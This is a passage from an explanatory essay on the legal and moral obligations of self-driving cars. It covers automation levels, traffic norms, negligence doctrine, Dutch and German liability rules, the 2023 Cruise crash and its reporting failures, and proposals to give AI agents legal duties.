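# Self-driving cars as normative agents: what a driverless vehicle owes the state and other people

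## What is a self-driving car, and what is an obligation?

A self-driving car is one whose hardware and software can drive it for at least part of a journey without a person steering, braking or watching the road. Under traffic law, civil law and ordinary morality, drivers have obligations such as keeping to the speed limit, giving way at crossings and taking care not to injure anyone. Legislators and judges developed the legal rules for human drivers, who can read a sign, understand a reprimand and pay a fine. A self-driving car makes the same choices on the same streets, so somebody has to work out what the rules require of its behaviour, whom they bind and who is responsible for a breach.

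Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its driverless service to 14 US cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Driverless taxis also carry passengers in China and Dubai, though operators still keep to designated areas (Global Times, *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*).

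### What an automated driving system does

Engineers use the term automated driving system (ADS) for the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving while engaged. The operational part of that task is moment-to-moment steering, braking and accelerating. The tactical part is making short-range choices, such as when to change lane, how long to wait for a gap, or whether to pass a stopped vehicle. Neither part includes choosing the destination. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, the United Nations' draft global rules also treat an active ADS as performing all the tactical and operational functions.

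An ADS repeats a cycle of four steps many times a second. It first uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), often together with a detailed map, to estimate where the car is and what surrounds it. It then predicts where other road users are likely to be over the next few seconds. In the planning step, it compares possible paths and speeds and selects one. Finally, control software turns the selected path into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. Some developers build these steps as separate modules, while others train a single network that runs from sensor data to a path, in which case the four steps describe what the system does more than how it is built.

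Traffic rules bear most directly on planning, because planning determines what the car does, but following them also depends heavily on sensing. Henry Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, a 2017 case study of Dutch law, discusses a rule that forbids road users to cut across military columns and motorised funeral processions. A planner can apply that rule only if something earlier in the cycle has recognised a row of cars as a funeral procession. Similarly, a car that detects a police officer merely as a pedestrian may avoid a collision but still disobey the officer's signal to stop.

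Not every car with automated features has an ADS. The usual scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. At Level 1 the system helps the driver with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver supervises continually. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under defined conditions, but a human must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 the system also drives only under defined conditions, but it doesn't need a human to take over to keep risk down. Level 5 would cover all conditions in which humans can drive. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS.

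The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car may operate at Level 2 on a side street and at Level 4 on a mapped avenue. SAE International also defines the levels by the role each party is meant to have under the system's design, regardless of what that party does. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it. The role resembles a duty in that a person can have it and fail to fulfill it. However, the document is a taxonomy, and SAE International states that it is not a safety standard. Legislatures and courts decide whether the law attaches duties to these roles.

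The levels help to explain why the question of obligations becomes difficult only where no human is driving. If a Level 2 car drifts over a solid line, the person in the front seat should have prevented it, and a rule addressed to "the driver" clearly applies to that person. Level 3 is less clear, because in some countries the human may lawfully do something else until the alert comes. In a Level 4 taxi with an empty front seat, nobody is obviously the driver, and statutes differ on whom they name instead. Prakken concludes that in such cases one can no longer regard the rules as regulating human behaviour, because the machine is acting. He adds that humans will often have no chance to check or override its decision. Either the people who design the system must then judge in advance whether a manoeuvre is lawful, or the system itself must do so during the drive.

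### Norms and limits

A norm is a rule, which can be broken, about what someone or something must, may or must not do. An obligation is a norm that requires an action, such as giving way to a tram. A prohibition forbids an action, and a permission allows one. Logicians usually define the three in terms of each other. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, then p is prohibited when O(not-p) holds, and p is permitted when O(not-p) does not hold. On this definition, anything the rules don't mention is permitted.

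Lawmakers nevertheless write permissions down, and in traffic law these mostly serve as exceptions. Prakken gives the example of two Dutch provisions, one requiring drivers to keep to the right as much as possible and the other allowing cyclists to ride in pairs. Without the second, the outer cyclist would arguably breach the first.

He also observes that general criminal law consists of prohibitions, while traffic law mostly specifies obligations. Logically, one can rewrite either as the other, but complying with them differs in practice. A person can obey the laws against theft and assault by doing nothing, but a car on the road has to keep right, give way and clear the junction, and sometimes standing still is an offence.

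Prakken suggests that a speed limit is arguably only a prohibition on driving faster, not a permission to drive at any speed up to the limit. The distinction matters in the case of a Google test car that Californian police stopped for doing 24 mph on a road with a 35 mph limit, with a long queue behind it. Google had capped its test cars at 25 mph for safety. The police relied on a state rule against driving so slowly as to impede the normal and reasonable movement of traffic. That rule would contradict a permission to drive at any speed up to 35 mph, but it is consistent with a prohibition on driving faster, so the car broke the state rule while obeying the speed limit. An engineer who enters the limit into the planner as "any speed from 0 to 35 is acceptable" has encoded the wrong norm.

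Norms also differ from physical limits, although software can represent both as a number that the speed should stay below. The statement that a car cannot do 300 km/h describes its motor, its gearing and the drag of the air, and it is false if the car is ever recorded at 301 km/h. If the car does 60 in a 50 km/h zone, however, the speed limit is still valid and the car's behaviour is at fault. A norm therefore has a point only where the car is able to break it.

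Engineers can deliberately blur this difference. They might fit a device that holds the car to 50 km/h, so that it cannot break the limit while the device works. Prakken uses the term "regimentation" for designing a system so that it is guaranteed not to misbehave, which is one of several approaches open to a designer. The legal limit still applies when an engineer regiments it. If the device fails and the car does 60, that is a breach of the rule as well as a malfunction.

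### Three questions that people run together

The phrase "the car's obligations" covers three questions that discussions of driverless cars often treat as one: what behaviour a rule requires on the road, who has the duty to bring that behaviour about, and who pays or faces punishment when it does not occur.

When people drive their own cars, these questions rarely need separating, because the same person has to know the rule, follow it and pay the fine. But the questions can have different answers even without automation. Under Dutch law, the owner of a motor vehicle that hits a pedestrian or cyclist is liable for the damage unless the owner proves force majeure, a defence that courts seldom accept. The owner may therefore have to pay even if nobody was negligent and the car followed every traffic rule. Conversely, someone who drives at 60 km/h down an empty street with a 50 km/h limit breaks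 a rule but owes nobody compensation.

Prakken's central point is that the question of required behaviour arises whatever the answers to the other two. Even if a human remains legally responsible for the machine, he argues, that human has to ensure that its behaviour complies with the human's legal duties. For the duty to keep right, a legislature might treat the manufacturer, the person in the car, or conceivably the car itself as the driver. In each case somebody has to make the vehicle keep right, and the engineering problem is the same. He thinks the question of who counts as the driver becomes a problem when a court or an official has to classify past behaviour.

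The argument is sound for rules about how a vehicle moves, which make up most of the traffic code. It is weaker where a norm refers to the person it binds. For example, no style of driving could fulfil a duty to give one's name after a collision. Dutch law also prohibits causing death or serious injury in traffic through one's own fault, and this provision is hard to apply without first deciding who or what can be at fault. Prakken sets it aside because its main purpose is to allow heavier sanctions and it adds little guidance on how to drive. That seems right for a designer, but a prosecutor could not set the provision aside so easily.

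Regulators have begun to test how driverless cars behave separately from the question of liability. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations provide for simulations, track tests and trials on real roads to check whether vehicles comply with traffic rules, according to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International. A tester can check on a track whether a car gives way at a crossing without knowing who would be liable if it did not.

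### One street

In this example, a street has a 50 km/h limit, one lane in each direction and a solid centre line. A car with its Level 4 ADS engaged and nobody in the driver's seat approaches a van that has stopped in its lane. Just beyond the van is a pedestrian crossing, which the van partly hides from the car's sensors. A cyclist is riding close by, and another car is following.

Several kinds of norms apply here at once. The speed limit prohibits going faster than 50, and the solid line ordinarily prohibits crossing into the other lane. The pedestrian crossing creates a conditional obligation, since the car must give way only if somebody is on it. The cyclist, and anyone hidden by the van, can expect the car not to injure them through careless driving, though no number or painted line defines what that requires. The car behind matters too. Dutch law, for example, has a general prohibition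 on causing danger on the road or impeding traffic, so driving too slowly can violate it, as can driving too fast.

Physical limits also apply in the same scene. The distance a car needs to stop is vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, plausible values for a dry road, the car needs about 21 metres from 50 km/h and about 9 metres from 30 km/h. A norm cannot shorten those distances, but it can require a speed that allows for them. One Dutch rule requires drivers to be able to stop, at all times, within the distance they can see to be clear. If the van leaves only 10 metres of road in clear view, a car that passes it at 50 km/h keeps to the speed limit but breaks the visibility rule, while a car that passes at 30 km/h complies with both.

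The car could also wait behind the van for as long as it stays there, which would respect the solid line but hold up the traffic behind. Or it could cross the line and go round. Prakken describes almost the same manoeuvre, passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden and nothing is approaching, as illegal but socially acceptable. He infers that designers should think of an autonomous vehicle as "rule-guided" and not "rule-governed", with the law as one influence on its behaviour among others, such as social convention, the purpose of the trip and common sense. Not everyone will accept that a manufacturer may plan for illegal manoeuvres, especially with a half-hidden crossing ahead. But he notes that even a rule-guided design has to specify what the law requires.

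## What does a car on the road owe the state, and what does it owe other people?

If the car passes the stopped van at 60 km/h on an otherwise empty street, the police can fine someone although nobody is hurt. If it keeps to the limit but hits a pedestrian whom a careful driver would have expected behind the van, she can sue for her injuries whether or not the police take an interest. The speeding breaks a public-law duty, which the driver owes to the state and the state enforces. Hitting the pedestrian breaks a directed duty, which the driver owes to a particular person and which wrongs that person if broken. ("The driver" here means whoever or whatever the law holds to the duty, human or not.)

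Drivers owe it to the state to keep to speed limits, obey signals, register their vehicles and report certain crashes. They also have to obey police officers, and this duty overrides many of the others. Prakken notes that under Dutch rules an authorised officer's instructions take priority over traffic signs and general rules. A car must therefore stop on a junction if an officer orders it to, although blocking a junction is otherwise an offence. Drivers owe individuals reasonable care, compensation where the law makes them liable, and help after a crash. They owe several duties, including giving way to a pedestrian, to both the state and individuals.

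### Duties and claims

Lawyers usually describe duties between persons in terms that the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld set out in 1913. Hohfeld complained that judges used the word "right" for several different things. In the strict sense, he argued, a right is a claim, and every claim corresponds to somebody else's duty. Saying that a landowner has a claim that a neighbour stay off the land describes the same relation as saying that the neighbour has a duty to the landowner to stay off.

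The logician's formula O(p), "p is obligatory", omits who owes the duty and to whom. The fuller formula O(a, b, p) means that a owes it to b to bring about p. On Hohfeld's account, it holds exactly when b has a claim against a that p. If p is "the car gives way", then both O(driver, pedestrian, p) and O(driver, state, p) hold when a pedestrian is on the crossing. Braking once fulfils both duties. If the car fails to brake, the state can impose a fine even if the pedestrian jumps clear, and the pedestrian can seek damages if she is hurt.

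Hohfeld distinguished claims from liberties, which he called privileges. A liberty is only the absence of a duty to do otherwise. Somebody standing on the pavement is at liberty to watch the traffic, but this gives her no claim that it should stop. Hohfeld also described powers, which are abilities to change such relations. For example, the holder of a claim can waive it, which releases the other party from the duty.

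A pedestrian who waves the car on at the crossing gives up her own claim to go first, but she cannot waive the car's duty to the state to follow the traffic rule. If she steps back onto the pavement, the rule no longer applies because nobody is on the crossing. If she stays in the road and the car squeezes past her, a police officer could still issue a fine.

Philosophers disagree about how important this power is. H. L. A. Hart treated control over another person's duty as central to having a right. Others hold that a person has a claim whenever the duty exists to protect that person's interests, even if he or she cannot waive it. Small children are a difficulty for Hart's view, because a four-year-old cannot validly release a driver from a duty, yet a driver who carelessly hits a four-year-old clearly wrongs the child.

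### Negligence as a wrong to someone

Cardozo (1928) gave the best-known judicial account of negligence as a directed wrong in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*. Helen Palsgraf was waiting on a railway platform when two guards helped a man onto a moving train. He dropped a small package of fireworks wrapped in newspaper. The fireworks exploded, and the shock knocked over some scales many feet away, which struck her. She sued the railway, and the New York Court of Appeals rejected her claim.

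Benjamin Cardozo, the court's chief judge, reasoned that the guards might have been careless towards the man and his package, but nothing about the package suggested danger to someone standing where Palsgraf stood. She had to show a violation of her own right, not just a wrong to somebody else. Cardozo quoted an English judge's remark that negligence and duty are "strictly correlative", which is close to Hohfeld's pairing. He added that letting a victim enforce someone else's right would ignore the difference between tort (the law of civil wrongs) and crime.

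Cardozo gives the example of reckless speed in a crowded street, which is wrongful in relation to other travellers because a vigilant person would see the risk to them. The same driving on a race course would not be wrongful. On the street with the van, the driver therefore owes care to the cyclist, the people in the car behind and anyone who may be about to step out, even someone out of sight, if a careful driver would recognise the possibility.

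Judge William Andrews dissented. He argued that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to threaten the safety of others unreasonably, so a driver who speeds down Broadway is negligent even if he misses the approaching car by an inch. Anyone the negligent act injures may sue, as long as the act was the "proximate cause" of the injury. Andrews admitted that nobody had fully defined this phrase.

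Cardozo and Andrews would usually agree about ordinary collisions, because the people cars hit are nearly always people a careful driver would have had in mind. They differ more over a car that does 60 on an empty street. Cardozo would say it wronged nobody, whereas Andrews described careless driving as a wrong even to people who might have been there. The state can impose a fine under either view.

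### How a broken traffic rule supports a claim

After a crash, the injured person often points to a traffic rule that the other driver broke. Under the US doctrine of negligence per se, an unexcused breach of a safety statute counts as negligence in itself in a civil claim. Courts recognise some excuses, but a driver cannot simply argue that breaking the rule was reasonable.

The classic case is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), from the Court of Appeals of New York, again with an opinion by Cardozo. On an August night in 1915, a car collided with a horse-drawn buggy on a curve near Tarrytown. The buggy had no lights, although a statute required them. Its driver died, and his widow sued. The trial judge told the jurors they could treat the missing lights as innocent or culpable. They found that the car had strayed from its side of the road and that the dead man was blameless.

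The appeal judges held that this instruction was wrong. The legislature required lights to protect other travellers, so omitting them without an excuse was negligent. Jurors had no power to relax the duty "that one traveler on the highway owes under the statute to another". On this reading, a legislature that writes a safety rule for the road also settles part of what road users owe each other. In this case the victim had broken the rule, so his breach counted against the claim for his death.

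Breaking the rule creates liability only if the breach caused the harm. With the delay and braking from the earlier example, a car needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 28 from 60. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, a car doing 50 stops in time and a car doing 60 hits her at about 24 km/h. If she steps out 10 metres ahead, both cars hit her, the slower one at about 44 km/h and the faster at about 57. In the second case, speeding did not cause the collision, though she could argue that it made her injuries worse.

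The Court of Appeals of New York also noted that courts had applied a less strict rule to local ordinances, treating a breach as only some evidence of negligence, a distinction that had already attracted criticism. This could matter for driving, since local authorities often set limits and restrictions on particular streets. In a civil claim, a court might give different weight to two 50 km/h signs that a car's software treats identically.

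A rule's purpose also limits the duty it creates. Petersen, in *Gorris v. Scott*, summarises an English case of 1874 about sheep that a storm washed off a ship. An order under the *Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869* required ships to keep animals in pens of a set size, and the owner of the sheep alleged that the carrier had neglected to do so. Pens might well have kept the sheep on board. But the purpose stated in the Act's preamble was to prevent the introduction and spread of disease, and the Court of Exchequer rejected the claim. Under *Gorris v Scott*, courts use a statute's language and context to identify its purpose, and use that purpose to determine the scope of the duty.

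If the van has stayed too long in a loading bay and a cyclist runs into it, the cyclist probably can't rely on the time limit in a claim against the driver, because such limits exist to share out scarce space. But a ban on stopping beside a crossing exists to let drivers and pedestrians see each other, so a pedestrian hit by a car that emerged from behind the van could rely on that ban in a claim against the van's driver. The state might still charge the same fine for breaking either rule.

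Section 823(1) of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* makes a person liable for unlawfully injuring another's life, body, health, freedom, property or other right, whether intentionally or negligently. Section 823(2) brings a purpose test into general tort law by extending liability to anyone who breaches a statute that "is intended to protect another person". The civil claim requires fault even if the statute can be breached without it. Fault is therefore a separate requirement in German law, whereas under *Martin v. Herzog* the unexcused breach is itself the negligence.

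Section 823(2) doesn't repeat the list of interests in section 823(1), so it can cover losses that section 823(1) leaves out. Suppose a driverless car blocks a junction and a courier loses an hour's earnings, but the car doesn't injure him or damage his property. To claim under section 823(2), he would need to show that the rule against blocking junctions was meant to protect people from this kind of financial loss, which seems difficult.

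A legislature can also rule out such claims in advance. The commentary *A. Legislation* describes a German act on corporate due diligence that gives a federal office wide enforcement powers but states that breaches of its duties cannot be the basis of civil liability. The legislative materials explain that these duties are not protective norms under section 823(2). Whether a duty to the state is also a duty to the people who benefit from it therefore depends on what the legislature intended, which engineers cannot infer from the behaviour that the rule requires.

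### Dutch law and other people's mistakes

Dutch law brings public-law and directed duties close together. On the public side, Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act is a general ban on endangering or impeding traffic. According to Prakken, it covers dangerous driving that no specific rule forbids, and it creates an implicit exception to specific rules when following them would cause danger or obstruct traffic. The exception prevails because Article 5 is part of a statute, while most of the detailed rules are in a lower-ranking regulation. A car that passes the half-hidden crossing at 45 km/h while children play around the van can violate Article 5 even though it is within the speed limit.

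Article 185 of the same act makes the owner civilly liable to pedestrians and cyclists unless the accident was due to force majeure. The reasoning is that motor vehicles are inherently dangerous and their drivers choose to accept the risk, so the law should protect more vulnerable road users. Unusual weather generally doesn't count as force majeure. A technical defect in the vehicle doesn't either, so the owner of a driverless car presumably could not use a failed sensor as a defence.

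Dutch courts also expect drivers to anticipate other people's mistakes. When the injured person is over 14, the owner avoids liability only if the driver was blameless and the mistake was so improbable that nobody could reasonably expect the driver to allow for it. Courts have not considered failing to give way, cycling without a light or suddenly crossing a road improbable enough, though such mistakes can lead a court to divide the damages between the parties. When the injured person is a child under 14, the owner must show that the child's recklessness bordered on intent, and courts almost never accept this defence.

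Prakken infers that drivers should avoid collisions "at all reasonable costs", which is more than the detailed traffic rules require. He adds that drivers should take extra care near obstacles and pedestrian crossings, and the street with the van has both. If a ten-year-old runs out from behind the van, the owner will almost certainly have to pay, even if the car kept to the speed limit and braked at once.

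Article 185 less clearly imposes an obligation to drive more carefully, since an owner who pays in full has done what it requires. Prakken says liability rules give "cues" for behaviour because rational drivers will want to avoid paying damages. A company with a large fleet might calculate that paying for occasional injuries costs less than slowing every car down. But Article 5 would still apply to the company, and paying damages would not entitle it to endanger people. The case law also considers whether the driver was in any way to blame, so it describes a standard of driving as well as liability for accidents.

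### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A crash in San Francisco raised both kinds of duty within a few hours. Much of the detail comes from a report that the robotaxi company involved, Cruise (2024), commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They did not interview the regulators, so their account of the meetings with officials relies mainly on recollections and records from Cruise's side.

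At about 9:29 p.m. a woman entered a crosswalk against a red light and paused in the road. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car also hit her and then stopped.

According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), the car did not detect that she was underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (about 6 metres). Cruise explained that the car had classified the frontal collision as a side impact.

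California requires a driver to stop after a crash that injures someone. This public-law duty also protects the injured person, since a driver who leaves cannot help her. The police cited the Nissan's driver under this law and for failing to yield to a pedestrian. They judged that driver "most at fault", though they also cited the injured woman for a violation. The Cruise car met the immediate duty to stop, but this did not determine what it should do next. Pulling over after a minor side impact can be sensible because it clears the lane for other traffic, but doing so with a person under the car injures her further.

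The car owed the pedestrian herself a duty not to worsen her injuries. Neither the Nissan driver's greater fault for the first collision nor the pedestrian's decision to cross against the light cancelled that duty, although her decision could affect how much compensation she receives. Whether the misclassification was negligent depends on what reasonable care requires of a machine.

The driver also had a duty to help her. A human driver can get out, look under the car and speak to the injured person within seconds, but an empty car depends on people elsewhere. Cruise's remote assistance team in Arizona received the first reports of accidents, and Cruise support staff reached the scene within 10 to 15 minutes. Fire department rescuers found the woman pinned beneath the car with multiple traumatic injuries.

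Cruise owed the authorities a truthful report. At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise director messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed officials later that day. Cruise's representatives decided to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing the full video clearly. Fortune (2024) reported that Quinn Emanuel criticised this "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure.

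The company's written reports had the same gap. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, required Cruise to report within a day what happened before, during and after the crash. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise left out the dragging and did not correct this in its ten-day report. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report. NHTSA received the full video the day after the crash, but a regulator that asks for a written account is entitled to one and should not have to discover the central fact in a video.

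California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging when they first met. The department said Cruise had shown it only part of the video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play all of it, but could not conclusively establish which version the department saw. NHTSA opened an investigation, and a safety recall followed. On 1 December the CPUC ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. The company offered a settlement in January 2024.

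Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed by January 2024 did not establish that Cruise's staff had tried to mislead regulators. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, and the company admitted the charge and accepted responsibility. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise had to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, run a safety compliance programme and report annually to prosecutors, who can revive the case if Cruise breaks the agreement.

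The fine punished a false report to the government and went to the government, so it did not compensate the woman for her injury. She could settle her own injury claim, but she could not excuse the false report. Other driving duties also divide into those owed to the state and those owed to other people, though the details vary between countries.

| Duty | Owed to | Enforced by | Can it be waived? |
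|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the speed limit | The state | Police and prosecutors | Not by other road users |
| Obey a police officer's signal | The state | Police and prosecutors | Only by someone with official authority |
| Give way to a pedestrian on a crossing | The state and the pedestrian | Police; the pedestrian through a civil claim if injured | The pedestrian can give up her turn but cannot suspend the traffic rule |
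| Take reasonable care | People whom the driving foreseeably endangers | The injured person, in the civil courts | Partly; the law may restrict waivers made before an injury |
| Pay compensation | The injured person | The injured person, in the civil courts | Yes, usually through a settlement |
| Stop after an injury crash | The state and the injured person | Police and prosecutors; sometimes also a civil claim | The injured person cannot cancel the duty to the state |
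| Help the injured person | The injured person and, where a statute requires help, the state | Prosecutors; sometimes also a civil claim | A competent adult can refuse help |
| Report the crash truthfully | The authorities | Regulators and prosecutors | Not by the injured person |

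## Can a machine have an obligation?

In the formula O(a, b, p), b can be the pedestrian or the state whether or not a human is driving. It is harder to say what a can be. If the car with the empty front seat crosses the solid line to pass the van, some lawyers would say that the duty to stay behind the line must belong to the manufacturer or the owner, because only a person or a company can owe such a duty. Others would say that the car broke the rule, but mean only that a human who drove the same way would have broken it. One could also argue that the law can place the duty on the car itself.

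### Duties for people only

*Law-Following AI*, an article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues in the *Fordham Law Review*, describes the traditional view that the law gives orders to people, before arguing for a change. On this view, the law regulates companies and governments through the humans who act for them, and it protects animals by placing duties on humans. An animal can act but cannot break the law, which is why the old practice of trying animals now seems strange. In 2014 a New York appeal court said that chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties".

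A driverless car would then be like a lift, which carries passengers without a human operator. If a lift's doors crush somebody, lawyers consider whether the manufacturer, the building's owner or the maintenance firm is responsible, but not whether the lift was careless. In the formula, the duty becomes O(manufacturer, state, the car stays behind the line), and the car appears only in the description of what the manufacturer must bring about.

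Whether a duty on the manufacturer can fully replace a duty on the car depends on how lawmakers word it. If the manufacturer must take reasonable care to design a car that respects solid lines, a single crossing may not breach the duty, because careful engineers can still produce a car that sometimes errs. If the manufacturer must ensure that the car doesn't cross solid lines, it breaches the duty the moment the car crosses one. The "ensure" wording therefore reproduces the traffic rule without giving the car any duty. It works only if the authorities can find the responsible company, the company can pay, and it is settled which company is responsible when one firm writes the software, another owns the car and a third watches it remotely.

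### Treating the car as if it were a human driver

O'Keefe (2025) notes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes no duties on AI systems, so telling them to follow it is currently like telling cows to follow it. He compares two solutions. Under what he calls the Fictive Approach, an AI system "violates" a law if a human who took the same action would have violated it. Under the Actual Approach, the law actually imposes the duty on the system, so "the car broke the speed limit" is true in the same way as "Jane Doe broke the speed limit".

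O'Keefe finds the fiction attractive because it requires no new legal category and probably matches what people mean when they say that an AI system infringed copyright. O'Keefe also notes that lawyers reason similarly about immunity. The King of England may be immune from prosecution, but one can still ask whether his conduct would be lawful if he were not. The first two points also hold for cars, since a newspaper can report that a robotaxi ran a red light without a theory of legal status. The comparison with the King is less exact because a car has no immunity to remove. Without his immunity, the King is still a human being, and courts already know how to apply legal rules to human beings.

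According to O'Keefe, the strongest reason for preferring actual duties is that AI agents may come to act in ways that are hard to compare with human conduct. They might copy themselves, erase their own memories or deal with hundreds of people at once. Judges would then have to decide whether actions that no human could take would be illegal if a human took them. O'Keefe has in mind software that works at a computer. His argument is much weaker for driving, because cars with and without human drivers use the same lanes and follow the same signals, and crossing a solid line is the same movement whoever or whatever is steering.

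Another problem with the comparison is that somebody has to decide which of the car's features the imagined human shares. A human who did literally what the driverless car did would have been driving without a licence and with nobody in the driver's seat, so the fiction already needs a human who is licensed, sober and behind the wheel. Suppose the car pulls out to pass the van and clips the cyclist, who is coming up from behind. A human might say that she had checked her mirror a second earlier and was now looking ahead, but the car's sensors cover every direction at once. If the court imagines a human with ordinary eyesight, it excuses the car for a limitation the car doesn't have, and if it imagines one who can see in every direction, it is no longer comparing the car with a human.

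Shared software causes a different problem for the Fictive Approach, which compares each car with one imagined driver. If a software update leads a whole fleet to wrongly assume that a crossing half-hidden by a van is empty, thousands of cars may make the same mistake on the same morning. Someone using the approach would find thousands of ordinary lapses and miss their common cause. It is also unclear whether the imagined driver should know what the company's other cars have recorded, such as children playing behind the van ten minutes earlier.

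The fiction therefore works well for rules about position, speed and signals, where a court only has to compare movements. It is less useful the more a rule depends on what the driver could see, knew or should have expected.

### A legal actor without rights

Part II of *Law-Following AI* (2025) makes the fuller case for actual duties. It proposes that AI agents should be "legal actors", meaning entities that have duties under the law and whose actions the law treats as their own. A legal person has rights as well. The paper argues that rights and duties can exist separately, because the law protects young children, people in a coma, future generations and even corpses while imposing few or no duties on them. It finds no reason why an entity could not have duties without rights.

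In Hohfeld's scheme, a party can have a duty without having any claims. A car could therefore owe a pedestrian a duty to give way, written O(car, pedestrian, the car gives way), even if nobody owed the car anything.

O'Keefe also argues that the fiction does not work for laws written specially for machines. For example, a rule might require an ADS to warn the person in the car ten seconds before it stops driving. No human driver could break that rule, so asking what a human would have violated gives no answer. This is a good argument against the fiction, and rules of this kind are likely to matter for cars, but it is weak against the traditional view because a legislature can order the manufacturer to build in the warning.

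He also suggests that courts may need doctrines for when several copies of an AI model count as one actor. If cars could collect penalty points, one software fault in 3,000 cars might count as one offence or as 3,000. Giving cars duties of their own would let courts address this problem directly, but treating the company as the offender is also workable, and it penalises those who can correct the software.

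Another of O'Keefe's reasons concerns *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work. Some scholars want to extend it to people who use AI agents. But the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, so the doctrine can cover an AI agent only if the agent has a duty it can breach. For cars, this matters only where the injured person has no easier way to get compensation. In the Netherlands, the owner is already liable to an injured pedestrian under Article 185. In a country where the pedestrian must prove negligence, she could rely on a tort by the car instead of identifying the engineer or department at fault. O'Keefe accepts that courts could use the fiction for this purpose too, though he thinks actual duties would be simpler.

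He adds that recognising AI agents as bearers of duties would make it easier to give them rights later, without committing anyone to do so. The option of adding rights seems to have little value for a driving system, since it is hard to say what rights it would use.

*Law-Following AI* also warns of a gap in accountability. It describes a prison where an AI system does a warden's job and withholds a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner could have sued a human warden, but the AI system isn't a person he can sue and the state in this example is immune, so he has no remedy. A robotaxi's passengers and victims don't face this gap because they can sue the company. It could arise with a driverless police car or military truck if the law let victims sue only the individual officer who drove it.

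### Who would pay the car's fine?

A car without rights cannot own money, so a fine against it would be pointless unless somebody set money aside to pay it. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that existing law shows how to do this. Spain recognises "entities without legal personality", which include investment funds and communities of flat owners. These entities have their own tax numbers, can hold separate assets and can be sued in their own name. Authorised unit trusts, a type of British investment fund, have a similar structure. In both countries a regulator must approve an investment fund before it operates, and the fund's members aren't automatically liable for its debts.

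For a robotaxi fleet, the proposal would mean a protected pool of money from which courts could take fines and damages. A regulator would approve the driving system before it went into service, review it after major changes, and be able to withdraw approval. This looks practical, and it resembles compulsory insurance combined with a permit, which a legislature could require without deciding whether the car has duties.

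Hernandez Delgado also mentions the admiralty procedure in which a claimant sues a ship itself. O'Keefe and colleagues instead interpret such proceedings as disputes about the legal relations between humans and a thing. The difference matters because people still act in all of these examples. Flat owners or their administrator decide to break a building code, managers invest a fund's money, and a crew steers the ship. The examples establish that the law allows suits and fines against something that isn't a person. They give much less support to the idea that the law can treat a movement no human chose as a machine's act.

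### Tools, knives and table saws

One objection to treating AI systems as legal actors is that they are tools under human control. After a stabbing, we blame the person who used the knife. *Law-Following AI* replies that an AI agent, unlike an ordinary tool, can work out whether an action would be illegal and then refrain from it. The paper argues that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

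The example leaves open whom the law would require to do this. Some table saws detect contact with skin and stop the blade within milliseconds. Nobody says that the saw has a duty to stop, and a government that wants every saw to do so will place the requirement on manufacturers. The same would be true of a knife with a simple sensor. Any force the example has comes from the idea that the knife recognises *murder*, which would require it to distinguish a killer from a surgeon or a cook and to apply a legal category to what it perceives.

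A self-driving car falls between the saw and this imaginary knife. It responds to painted lines, signals and posted limits, which matter to it only because of the law, since a solid line is as easy to drive over as a broken one. But in a conventional design, engineers read the traffic code, decide what it requires and build the result into the system. *Law-Following AI* is about agents that could do any computer task as well as a human expert, including finding a statute, interpreting it and consulting a lawyer in a difficult case, and it bases its argument for imposing duties on that ability. A legislature could still declare a car to be a legal actor, since the definition depends only on what the law does, but it could not rely on the same justification unless the car could interpret rules for itself.

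The authors deny that duties for AI agents would relieve developers and users of responsibility. They want the law to require developers and users to ensure that their agents follow the law. For a car, O(company, state, the car gives way) would continue to hold alongside O(car, state, the car gives way). Supporters of the car's duty therefore need to explain what it adds to the company's.

### Intention and knowledge

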